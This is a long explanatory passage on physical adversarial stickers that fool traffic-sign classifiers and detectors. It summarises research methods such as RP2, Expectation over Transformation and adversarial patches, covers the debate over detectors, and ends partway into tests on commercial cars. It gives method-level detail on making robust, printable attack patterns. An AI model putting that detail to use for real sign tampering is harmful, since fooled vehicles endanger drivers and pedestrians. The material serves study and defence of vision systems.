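# Physical adversarial stickers on traffic signs and other objects: what perceptual similarity measures show about them, and whether distance to training data can stop them

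## What is a physical adversarial sticker?

A physical adversarial sticker is a printed mark that makes an image classifier misclassify an object, such as a road sign, that people still recognise. In the best-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real American stop sign, and their classifier labelled photographs of it Speed Limit 45. To a passer-by, it would have looked like a vandalised stop sign.

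The resemblance to vandalism was deliberate, since graffiti on road signs is common enough that most people ignore it. Real graffiti can occasionally mislead a classifier too. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) examined the errors of the best program in a German traffic-sign competition and found a few signs partly covered by reflections or graffiti, all of them easy for people to recognise. An attacker relies less on chance, using a computer to search for a pattern that pushes the classifier towards an error and then printing that pattern. A photograph of the stickered sign is then an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still get it right.

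### Classifiers, detectors and their training images

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values and outputs one number for each possible class. These numbers add up to 1. The class with the largest number is the classifier's answer, and that number is its confidence. Most of the classifiers in these experiments are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps (layers) with many adjustable numbers. Developers tune those numbers on training data, which consists of images already labeled correctly. For the stickered stop sign, seen straight on from 5 feet, Speed Limit 45 got 0.64 and the runner-up, Lane Ends, got 0.11. From the same distance at 45 degrees, Speed Limit 45 got 0.37 and Stop got 0.31.

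A network can be very confident in a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten digits, and one network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Each layer between input and output turns the image into a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each image is a point in a feature space, and images that the network handles alike tend to lie close together. The final stage has the comparatively simple job of drawing boundaries through that space. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, kept the first 37 layers of an existing 39-layer network unchanged and trained only a new final stage, on about 40 photographs per person. The resulting network named the right person in over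 96% of test photographs. Stallkamp and colleagues drew a similar map of traffic signs using older, hand-designed features. Even in two dimensions, the sign shapes separated, with diamonds between the upward-pointing and downward-pointing triangles.

A classifier only names what is in front of it. A detector also has to find the object in the scene. The difference is plain from two German collections. In the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB Dataset*, which is for classifiers, each image holds one sign with a margin of about 10% around it. The 900 images of the same institute's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* hold anything from no sign to six. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers and cropped each photograph by hand before classification, a service that nobody performs for a moving car. (Some of the literature uses "detector" for a program that flags adversarial examples,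 which is a different thing.)

Most of the sticker experiments use one of two sets of training images. One is UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which has 7,855 labelled signs of 47 American types on 6,610 video frames. Some of the frames are greyscale, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. Eykholt and colleagues trained a small network, LISA-CNN, on the 17 most common types, and it reached 91% accuracy on test images.

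GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is larger, with 51,840 images in 43 classes, which Stallkamp and colleagues drew from about ten hours of daytime driving. On its test images the best program, a committee of neural networks, scored 99.46%, against 98.84% for people on average and 99.22% for the best single person. So stickers can fool classifiers from a family that beats people on ordinary signs. The images show only a little over 1,700 physical signs, each in 30 frames from one drive past it, so the set is somewhat less varied than its image count suggests. Eykholt and colleagues also trained a classifier on GTSRB, called GTSRB-CNN, which reached 95.7% accuracy. They had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones from LISA.

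### How researchers describe an attack

A threat model describes what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals, including its parameter values, and in a black-box attack the attacker does not. Black-box attacks are possible largely because an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, which Akhtar and Mian (2018) call transferability in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. Eykholt and colleagues said they made the stop-sign attack white-box because an attacker might reconstruct a vehicle's model by reverse engineering, and because anyone designing a defence should want to know what a strong attacker can do.

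An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer. The attack success rate counts only those photographs for which the classifier was right without the sticker, so that the sticker gets no credit for errors that would have happened anyway. For a targeted attack:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\#\{\text{clean photo}\to\text{true class and stickered photo}\to\text{target class}\}}{\#\{\text{clean photo}\to\text{true class}\}}$$

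Each stickered photograph is paired with a clean one taken from the same distance and angle. The untargeted rate counts any wrong class, not just the target class, so it can be much higher than the targeted rate. In one trial, Eykholt and colleagues printed a Right Turn sign with a subtly altered arrow, aiming to have it classified as Stop. The classifier chose Stop from 11 of 15 camera positions and Yield or Added Lane from the other four, giving a targeted rate of 73% and an untargeted rate of 100%. The untargeted rate may matter more for road safety, since any misclassified sign is a hazard.

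### Faint changes everywhere, or a strong change in one place

Early work on adversarial examples mostly allowed the attacker to change every pixel, but only slightly. The usual limit is on the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ε a small number, often between 2 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so little can be enough. Suppose that part of a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values. The attacker moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the sum grows by

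$$\varepsilon\, m\, n$$

Each pixel value changes by at most a small amount, ε, but the effect on the network's output grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so very small changes to each can add up to a large effect. In one well-known demonstration, changing values by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change a network's answer.

A patch attack works under the opposite limit: the attacker may change a small region as much as he or she likes and must leave the rest alone. Such a change is small in L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, and very large in L-infinity distance. (L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on both the area and the strength of the change.) Stickers are the physical form of the patch attack. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how strong they have to be. A patch that moves k values by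 Δ each adds Δmk to the sum, and so matches the faint change only if

$$\Delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{k}$$

For a patch covering 6.5% of the image, Δ is about 15 times ε. The exact figure is unreliable because real networks are not linear and an attacker will look for a spot where the weights are large, but it suggests why stickers are visible.

Attackers accept a visible mark mainly because a camera can wipe out fainter changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, were the first to test whether faint changes survive being photographed. They printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and ran the cropped pictures through a classifier. When a coarse one-step method changed each pixel by at most 16 levels, the classifier got only 36.4% of the photographed prints right, against 79.8% for clean prints.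 A more refined method cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but accuracy rose back to 60.0% after printing and photographing, because the camera wiped out more of the finer adjustments. Some of the prints also fooled a phone app that ran a different model, an early demonstration of a black-box attack. These tests used sheets of paper in normal indoor light, with the phone held roughly straight in front, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cautions that the method seems to work only in such limited settings.

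Sharif and colleagues took the other route a few months later. When they altered a whole face digitally, an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel fooled the recognition system every time. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, about thirteen times the size of the attack. So they confined the change to a pair of spectacle frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there vary freely. Printing the frames cost about 22 cents. The system identified one man wearing such frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, and another, in larger frames, as Clive Owen in only 16%. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to a stop sign outdoors, where distance and angle keep changing and the attacker has no control over the background. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still describes physical patches as small and typically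 printed as posters or stickers.

Faint changes are less likely to fool a classifier after being photographed, but they still can. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the printing experiment, but printed and photographed every intermediate version of the altered image and used the classifier's response to each photograph to steer the next version. With changes limited to 4 levels per pixel, the classifier got all six test images wrong, compared with three of six under an ordinary attack with the same limit. The test was small, with six images, one printer and one phone, and the attacker needs to print and photograph each version. That would be much harder to arrange on a road, with a stranger's camera forty feet away. The claim that physical attacks have to be visible is therefore a good rule of thumb for road signs, but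 not a guarantee.

### Three distances

A sticker changes a few patches of a sign and leaves the sign recognisable, so it is tempting to say that the stickered sign is "close" to a normal one, or "far" from anything in the training data. Both claims could be true at once, because they concern different distances. Let x be a photograph of a clean stop sign, x′ a photograph of the same sign with stickers, and d any measure of how different two images are. Then there are:

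- the distance to the clean sign, $d(x',x)$;
- the distance to the true class, $\min_{z\in \text{Stop}} d(x',z)$, where z runs over the training images of stop signs;
- the distance to the mistaken class, $\min_{z\in \text{SL45}} d(x',z)$, where z runs over the training images of Speed Limit 45 signs.

For any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, such as L2, adding stickers can increase a sign's distance from the training stop signs by at most $d(x',x)$, the distance between the stickered and clean signs. So if the clean sign is close to the training stop signs and the stickers change it only slightly, the stickered sign is also close to them.

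The wrong answer, however, implies very little about how close the image is to the mistaken class. A classifier divides its feature space into regions, one per class, and most of each region contains no training images. A stickered stop sign in the Speed Limit 45 region may be near real speed-limit signs, near no training images at all, or just across the boundary and still nearer to stop signs. Only measuring the distances can show which is true, and the success of a defence that looks for unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the result.

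Each of the three distances can be measured in pixels, in the classifier's own features, or with a separate perceptual similarity measure, which is a formula or network meant to score how alike two images look to people. The choice can change the result. Pixel distance is simple, but shifting the whole sign by a few pixels can produce a large distance between two pictures that look the same. Feature distance is less sensitive to shifts, but it relies on the network under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early that adversarial examples cast doubt on the popular practice of using distance between network features to approximate perceived difference, because the network puts two images in different classes when people can barely tell them apart. A separate perceptual measure doesn't rely on the attacked classifier, though it may have its own weaknesses.

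Real photographs add complications that digital images don't have. A photograph of a stickered sign has no exact clean version to compare it with. Someone has to remove the stickers and take a second picture from the same spot, and any change in light or framing counts towards the distance along with the sticker. GTSRB also has 30 frames of each physical sign, so the nearest neighbour of a training image is likely to be another frame of the same sign. A sign that the car meets for the first time has no such near-duplicate, so a threshold for "normal" distance based on the training images alone will probably be too tight. In GTSRB-CNN, the stop signs come from American footage and the other classes from German footage, so comparing the distance to the true class with the distance to the mistaken class would partly measure the difference between the two countries' cameras and roads.

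## How is a sticker made to work from many distances and angles?

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows and tilts in the image, and the background behind it changes. A pattern that an attacker computes for one photograph will often fail on the next, even if the camera has moved only a little. But the attacker can put only one pattern on the sign, so that pattern has to mislead the classifier in nearly every photograph a passing camera might take. Eykholt and colleagues developed a method for finding such patterns, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Its central idea is to compute the pattern on many views of the sign at once.

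### What RP2 minimises

RP2 extends the usual attack on a single image. Let x be a photograph of the sign, δ the change to its pixels, f the classifier and y* the class that the attacker wants. A loss J measures how far the classifier's output is from y*, and it shrinks as the confidence in y* rises. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

$$\lambda\|\delta\|_p+J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

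The first term penalizes the size of the change, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A large λ gives a fainter pattern that is usually less reliable. The Right Turn sign with the subtly altered arrow came from a run with a raised λ. Because the attack is white-box, a computer can calculate how J would change if each pixel changed slightly, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat.

For a real sign, the quantity to minimise becomes

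$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the areas where the attacker plans to put stickers. Without the mask, the computer would also alter parts of the image that the attacker can't change in real life, such as the trees behind the sign.

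NPS is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took from the earlier work on spectacle frames by Sharif and colleagues. A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. If P is a set of printable colours and R(δ) the set of colours in the pattern, then

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies the colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. A pattern made only of printable colours therefore scores zero, and colours far from anything printable raise the score.

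The last term makes the sticker work from different positions. X^V is the range of views of the sign, and each x_i is one of them. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The computer makes others by cropping at random, changing the brightness and distorting the picture. The function T_i moves, turns and resizes the pattern so that it sits on the sign in view i as a real sticker would. 𝔼 is an average over these views, so a pattern that works very well in one view and fails in the rest gets a poor score.

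The weighted-sum picture of a network gives a rough idea of what this averaging does. Suppose that a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w, measures the evidence for the wrong class. T_i only moves and blends pixel values, so it is linear, and the average effect of the pattern over N views is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i} w\cdot T_i\delta=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i}T_i^{\top}w\Big)\cdot\delta$$

The bracket on the right is the average, over all views, of the weights mapped back onto the sign's surface. Fine detail in the weights lands on a different part of the sign in each view and mostly cancels out, so what remains is broad areas where the weights are all positive or all negative. An attacker targeting many views therefore probably needs larger blocks of colour and a stronger change than one targeting a single image. Real networks aren't linear, but the stop-sign stickers do look like this.

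### Where the stickers go

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that moving the mask changed how well the attack worked. They suggested that some parts of a sign affect the classifier more than others, and ran the search once to find those parts and again to target them. In the first run, the mask covered the whole sign and the size penalty was the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. In the second run, they used the L2 norm and a smaller mask, placed over the areas that the first run had changed most.

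The two norms lead to different patterns. Changing one pixel by 10 levels gives a penalty of 10 under either norm. Changing ten pixels by 1 level each also gives 10 under L1, but only about 3.2 under L2. L2 therefore favours spreading a change over many pixels. Spreading doesn't reduce the L1 penalty, so the computer changes a pixel only if that lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The changes that remain after the L1 run form a rough map of the sign's weak spots, and the L2 run then spreads changes effectively over the area around them.

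The mask also gives the stickers their graffiti-like shapes. One set imitated the words LOVE and HATE. Another, which Eykholt and colleagues called camouflage art, was an abstract arrangement of black and white stickers. The graffiti worked less well than the abstract art, possibly because letters cannot always cover the weak spots.

### Results on signs, a microwave and a mug

In the stationary stage of the tests, the experimenters photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They used five angles at 5 feet, from head-on to 60 degrees, but only head-on shots from 25 feet onwards. In the drive-by stage, they mounted a smartphone in a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it on a straight track at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a real vehicle would skip frames to save computing time and take a majority vote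 over the frames it did classify. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

They also attacked Inception-v3, a standard classifier for everyday objects, with a single sticker on a microwave and another on a coffee mug. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Classifier | Object and change | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, faint full-size poster | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
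| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, graffiti stickers | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, camouflage art | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stop sign, camouflage art | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
| Inception-v3 | Microwave, to phone | 9 of 10 (90%) | – |
| Inception-v3 | Mug, to cash machine | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | – |

The GTSRB-CNN row shows how the success rate is calculated. The attacker's target was Speed Limit 80, and the classifier gave that answer from 12 of the 15 positions, Stop from two and Keep Right from one. All 15 clean photographs counted as correct, so the targeted rate is 12/15, or 80%, and the untargeted rate is 13/15, or about 87%. Each position supplies one photograph, so a single different answer would shift either rate by almost 7 points. The failures don't follow a smooth pattern. At 10 feet the stickers worked head-on and at 30 degrees, but at 15 degrees the classifier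 answered Stop with a confidence of 0.75.

Distance did little to weaken the stickers. At 20 feet and beyond, every sticker design on the stop sign produced its target class every time, and GTSRB-CNN's confidence in Speed Limit 80 was 0.99 at 25, 30 and 40 feet. The graffiti did worst close up, failing from four of the five positions at 5 feet. Distance probably has little effect partly because the sign is cropped out and resized before classification, so it fills the classifier's input at 40 feet just as it does at 5 and loses mainly fine detail. The size of the sign also matters. With small signs printed on A4 paper, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports success rates that fall as the distance grows from 0.5 to 1.5 metres.

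The evidence on angles is thinner, because the experiments tested wide angles only from close up. This partly matches real driving. If a sign stands 10 feet to the side of the camera's path, the camera sees it at 45 degrees from 10 feet short of the sign, and at only about 14 degrees from 40 feet short. But a curve or a lane change could produce wider angles from further away, which the experiments didn't cover. According to *AngleRoCL* (2025), most patches designed for stop signs work only within a fixed or narrow range of viewing angles.

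In the drive-by tests, the camouflage art caused misclassification in enough frames that a majority vote over the whole approach would also be wrong. But the two sign classifiers were small and not especially accurate. LISA-CNN has only three convolutional layers and misclassifies about one in eleven ordinary test images. GTSRB-CNN's accuracy of 95.7% is below the average human score on the German signs.

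Hand-cropping also helped the attack, since it made each photograph match the ones RP2 had used to compute the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the camouflage-art photographs pseudo-randomly, keeping at least most of the sign in each picture. The targeted rate, which counts only the attacker's chosen wrong answer, fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The untargeted rate, which counts any answer other than Stop, was still 90% on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN.

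RP2 also needs access to the classifier's internals, and its inventors left black-box attacks as an open question. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) partly answered it in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They computed RP2 patches against small LISA and GTSRB classifiers, then tested the same patched images on four larger networks that had not been used to compute the patches. The patches reduced these networks' accuracy from at least 96% on clean signs to between 50% and 67% on German signs and between 44% and 57% on American ones.

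The same group printed a patch of two horizontal bars, covering about 19% of the surface of a real Speed Limit 35 sign, and photographed the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four networks got 10 of the 16 answers wrong. This isn't strictly a success rate, because it counts only the photographs with the sticker. Sixteen answers from four photographs are limited evidence, but they suggest that newer, more accurate classifiers can still be fooled.

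### Other designs

Photographing a sign from many positions is slow work. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the photographs with simulation. Their method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

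Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change in lighting or camera noise. The first part rewards confidence in the target class after the transformation. The second part penalises the difference between the altered and original images as the camera would record them. This difference is measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal perceived differences.

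A transformation can also be the rendering of a three-dimensional object as a picture. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's coloured surface, plus a constant, so a computer can calculate how each point affects the classifier's answer. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface designed to make Inception-v3 answer "rifle", and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. The classifier answered "rifle" for 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong answer for 16, and was right about two. For a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", the corresponding counts were 59, 31 and 10. Many of the other wrong answers were related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

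EOT needs no printability score because it treats the printer's colour errors as one more random transformation. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, which agrees with the averaging argument above.

The two groups worked at the same time and criticised each other's choices. Eykholt and colleagues warned that simulated transformations can miss physical effects, which is why RP2 mixes them with real photographs. Athalye and colleagues replied, in effect, that taking and preparing many photographs of every new object takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible, and that there is no obvious way to extend the approach to three dimensions. Their turtle fooled the classifier in very different light, which suggests that a crude simulation is often good enough. But neither group tested both methods on the same object,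 and the turtle's altered colours cover its whole surface, whereas a sticker covers only a small part of an object.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied a variant of EOT to a sticker and averaged over the surrounding scene as well. They looked for the patch p that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

where A transforms the patch by t and pastes it into picture x at location l. Pictures, locations and transformations all vary at random during the search, so the finished patch isn't tied to any particular scene. An RP2 sticker belongs in a fixed place on one type of sign. This patch can lie beside almost any object, and a stranger could download and print it. When Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, a network called VGG16 answered "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the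 patch on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%.

A universal patch has to be larger than one made for a single known image. It also has a preferred orientation, and Brown and colleagues recommended keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. They trained one version on five networks, and for a black-box test they trained on four and attacked the fifth. On another company's phone app, the printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't adjusted its colours for printing, which may partly explain the limited effect. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was far less effective than the computed patches, so the patches do more than add a recognisable toaster to the scene.

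All three of these methods compute a pattern. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, instead used ordinary colourful stickers and searched only for the best position and rotation. Their attack is black-box, meaning the attacker submits images and reads the returned scores. The search starts with 120 random placements, combines the more successful ones, tries nearby positions, and repeats for up to 30 rounds.

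Most of these tests were on face recognition. In digital images, the stickers made face classifiers misidentify up to 82% of faces, typically after about 500 queries. Producing a particular wrong name worked on these classifiers for at most 51%, even though the target was always the classifier's second choice for that face, which is presumably an easy one. Against systems that match a face to the most similar one in a database, it worked for up to 59%. (A smaller experiment on traffic signs attacked a detector.)

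Because the method relies on where the sticker is placed, it is less affected by the printer and camera errors that distort a computed pattern. Wei and colleagues put stickers on nine people's faces and filmed them turning their heads. The networks misidentified the person in 82% to 98% of frames, depending on the person and the network, even though the search had not averaged over views. The search did have to correct for the curve of the face, and without that correction the range fell to between 33% and 60%.

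The same experiments give the strongest evidence that placement matters. Wei and colleagues tried one sticker at every permitted position on each of 2,000 face images. The sticker's pattern never changed, so the difference between success and failure came from position alone. Among the faces where some position worked, the successful positions formed clusters on more than 96%, and about 60% of the faces had only one cluster. This clustering also explains why a slightly misplaced sticker can still work. Although the experiments used faces rather than road signs, they support the idea behind RP2's first run, for which Eykholt and colleagues gave no figures.

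### Why a small region can outweigh the rest

A patch that covers 3% of an image can override the rest of it. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied how this happens in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and pointed to two properties of the model's design.

The first is how far the patch's influence reaches. The network's last convolutional layer produces a grid of local features, each of which depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than a typical 224-by-224 input. A small patch therefore lies inside the receptive field of most features, although each feature depends mainly on the centre of its field. Xiang and colleagues classified each local feature on its own. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the patches raised the share of wrong local classifications from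 15.3% to 56.4%.

The second property is that the network averages. Its final score for class c is the mean of the local scores at N grid positions:

$$s_c=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_c^{(j)}$$

This formula doesn't limit how much one position can contribute. Suppose there are 49 positions, and 46 of them give Stop a score of 5 and Speed Limit 45 a score of 0. The other three, affected by a sticker, give Stop a score of 0 and Speed Limit 45 a score of 80. The totals are 230 for Stop and 240 for Speed Limit 45, so the three positions outweigh the other 46.

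These numbers are invented, but Xiang and colleagues did find that patches produce extremely large local scores for the wrong class. Their results on the full thousand-class ImageNet set show that the number of wrong local choices can't be the whole explanation. Nearly 60% of local choices were already wrong on clean images, yet ResNet-50 classifies most of those images correctly. The patches raised the share of wrong local choices to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the images.

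A comparison in *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) fits this account. Patches sharply changed about 13% of ResNet-50's internal features, whereas faint noise over the whole image had a more diffuse effect.

Many newer networks are transformers, which use attention. Each part of the image takes in information from the other parts, in proportions that the network calculates from the image itself. A patch can therefore change the proportions as well as the information. *DRIFT* (2026) measured attention in a robot-control model whose task was to pick up a bowl. The patched area made up 3.5% of the image but received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl", compared with 1.7% before the attack. In another robot model, *TAPDreamer* (2026) found that an optimised patch altered the internal representation far beyond its own area, while a random patch of the same size did not. Neither model classifies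 road signs, but two of the four networks that MohajerAnsari and colleagues misled were transformers, and something similar may happen inside them.

A training photograph may show several objects but usually has only one label, so a classifier has to learn which object is most prominent. Brown and colleagues believed that a patch exploits this by being more prominent to the network than anything in the real world. This could explain why the computed patch is better than a real toaster at making the classifier output "toaster". The explanation is less convincing for road signs, because each GTSRB training image contains a single sign and little else, so a classifier trained on them sees few competing objects.

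A patch can also strongly affect a classifier without being easy for people to notice. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) chooses where to place a digital patch using the ratio of two maps. One estimates how much each region contributes to the classifier's score for the true class, and the other estimates how easily people would notice a change there. The resulting patches were hard to see and made the classifier give the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. They also got past several defences that search an image for unusually prominent regions.

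## Do sticker attacks work on the systems in real vehicles?

Sticker attacks sometimes work on the systems in real vehicles, but much less often than the results on cropped photographs suggest. In the first large-scale test on commercial cars, only two of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked. Real vehicles are harder to fool partly because a car needs a detector, not just a classifier. In 2017 and 2018, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether stickers could fool a detector at all.

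### The dispute over detectors

The debate began with whether distance weakens the attacks. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a widely used detector, on the photographs. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered by one of the stronger attacks. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance spoils the attack, so a detector in a car driving towards an altered sign would still recognise it in most frames.

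These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The detection rate for the altered signs barely changed with distance, and the gap between clean and altered signs closed because YOLO also missed most of the clean signs at 1.5 metres.

Lu and colleagues also fixed a camera to a car's windscreen and drove towards a real stop sign with the printed signs attached one at a time. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise handled the altered and unaltered prints about equally well. However, none of the three attacks averaged over distances as RP2 does. The attack on YOLO was also designed to push the detector's entire output towards zero, including the coordinates of its boxes, which they acknowledged probably weakened it. So the experiments mainly showed that a pattern not designed for changing distances tends to fail when the distance changes.

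The same group next tested stickers made with RP2, which was designed to work at changing distances. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), they ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 group's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need significance testing.

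Lu and colleagues put the difference down largely to the RP2 group's cropping, which removed most of the effect of distance. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and its boxes are imprecise. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area shared by the predicted and true boxes}}{\text{total area covered by the two boxes}}$$

and a common standard accepts any box that scores at least 0.5. Suppose that the predicted box is the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction s of its width. Its score is then (1 − s)/(1 + s), which is still 0.5 when s is one third. A sticker therefore has to work even when the box around the sign is off by as much as a third of the sign's width. Detectors can also use the surroundings of the sign, which a tight crop removes.

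These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool, but they don't show that detectors are safe, and Lu and colleagues said they weren't claiming that. The RP2 group had computed its stickers to fool two small classifiers, so the test showed only that those stickers didn't transfer to detectors. Nobody had yet tried stickers computed to fool a detector.

By December 2017, both sides had tried to fool object detectors with altered stop signs. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put two rectangular stickers on a stop sign and filmed it. YOLO v2 detected the sign only when the camera was close. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, three of the four sceptics (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) computed patterns covering the whole sign to lower Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over many video frames. All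 three patterns worked digitally, but only the most extreme one made a clear difference after printing. Faster R-CNN found that sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for a real stop sign nearby. When they confined the pattern to a small, sticker-like region, it fooled the detector only occasionally, even digitally.

The fullest reply came the next year. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep the stop-sign probability low in every one of them. The new loss was therefore the highest such probability anywhere in the image:

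$$J_d=\max_{s,\,b}\;P(\text{Stop}\mid \text{cell } s,\ \text{box } b)$$

Early versions of the attack failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so the search placed and rotated the sign at random. It also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because pixelated patterns worked less well from further away. Eykholt and colleagues then filmed a full-size poster and a pair of stickers, starting 30 feet from the sign. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

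| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The Faster R-CNN rows are a black-box test, since the search used only YOLO. The stickers' outdoor figure of 18.9% is low enough to be consistent with the difficulty the sceptics had with small regions on the same detector. The percentages also include any frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign, and the paper gives no comparable miss rate for clean signs. The sceptics' tests suggest such misses could matter, particularly outdoors.

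The exchange showed that stickers can hide a stop sign from a standard detector, but that the attacker generally has to design them for detectors. It left open whether they threaten a car. Eykholt and colleagues filmed the sign from within 30 feet, a distance a car covers in about 0.8 seconds at 25 mph, so the car would normally need to have detected the sign earlier. They also tested the detector on its own, without the rest of a vehicle's software. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, points out that YOLO was a general-purpose detector and that "stop sign" was just one of the everyday objects it detected. A system built for road signs might behave differently.

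### Tests on commercial cars

A few groups have reported fooling real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered signs that consistently misled one car's perception system in real driving conditions. But success on one car may be only weak evidence that an attack would work on another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from popular brands, all model year 2023 or 2024. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. They chose three published methods for hiding signs: the detector version of RP2 and two later ones, which they call SIB and FTE. Since the cars' software is secret, they computed each pattern against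 one of two public detectors, YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. They tested each of the 30 combinations of method, detector and function in three drives on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine, at 5 mph.

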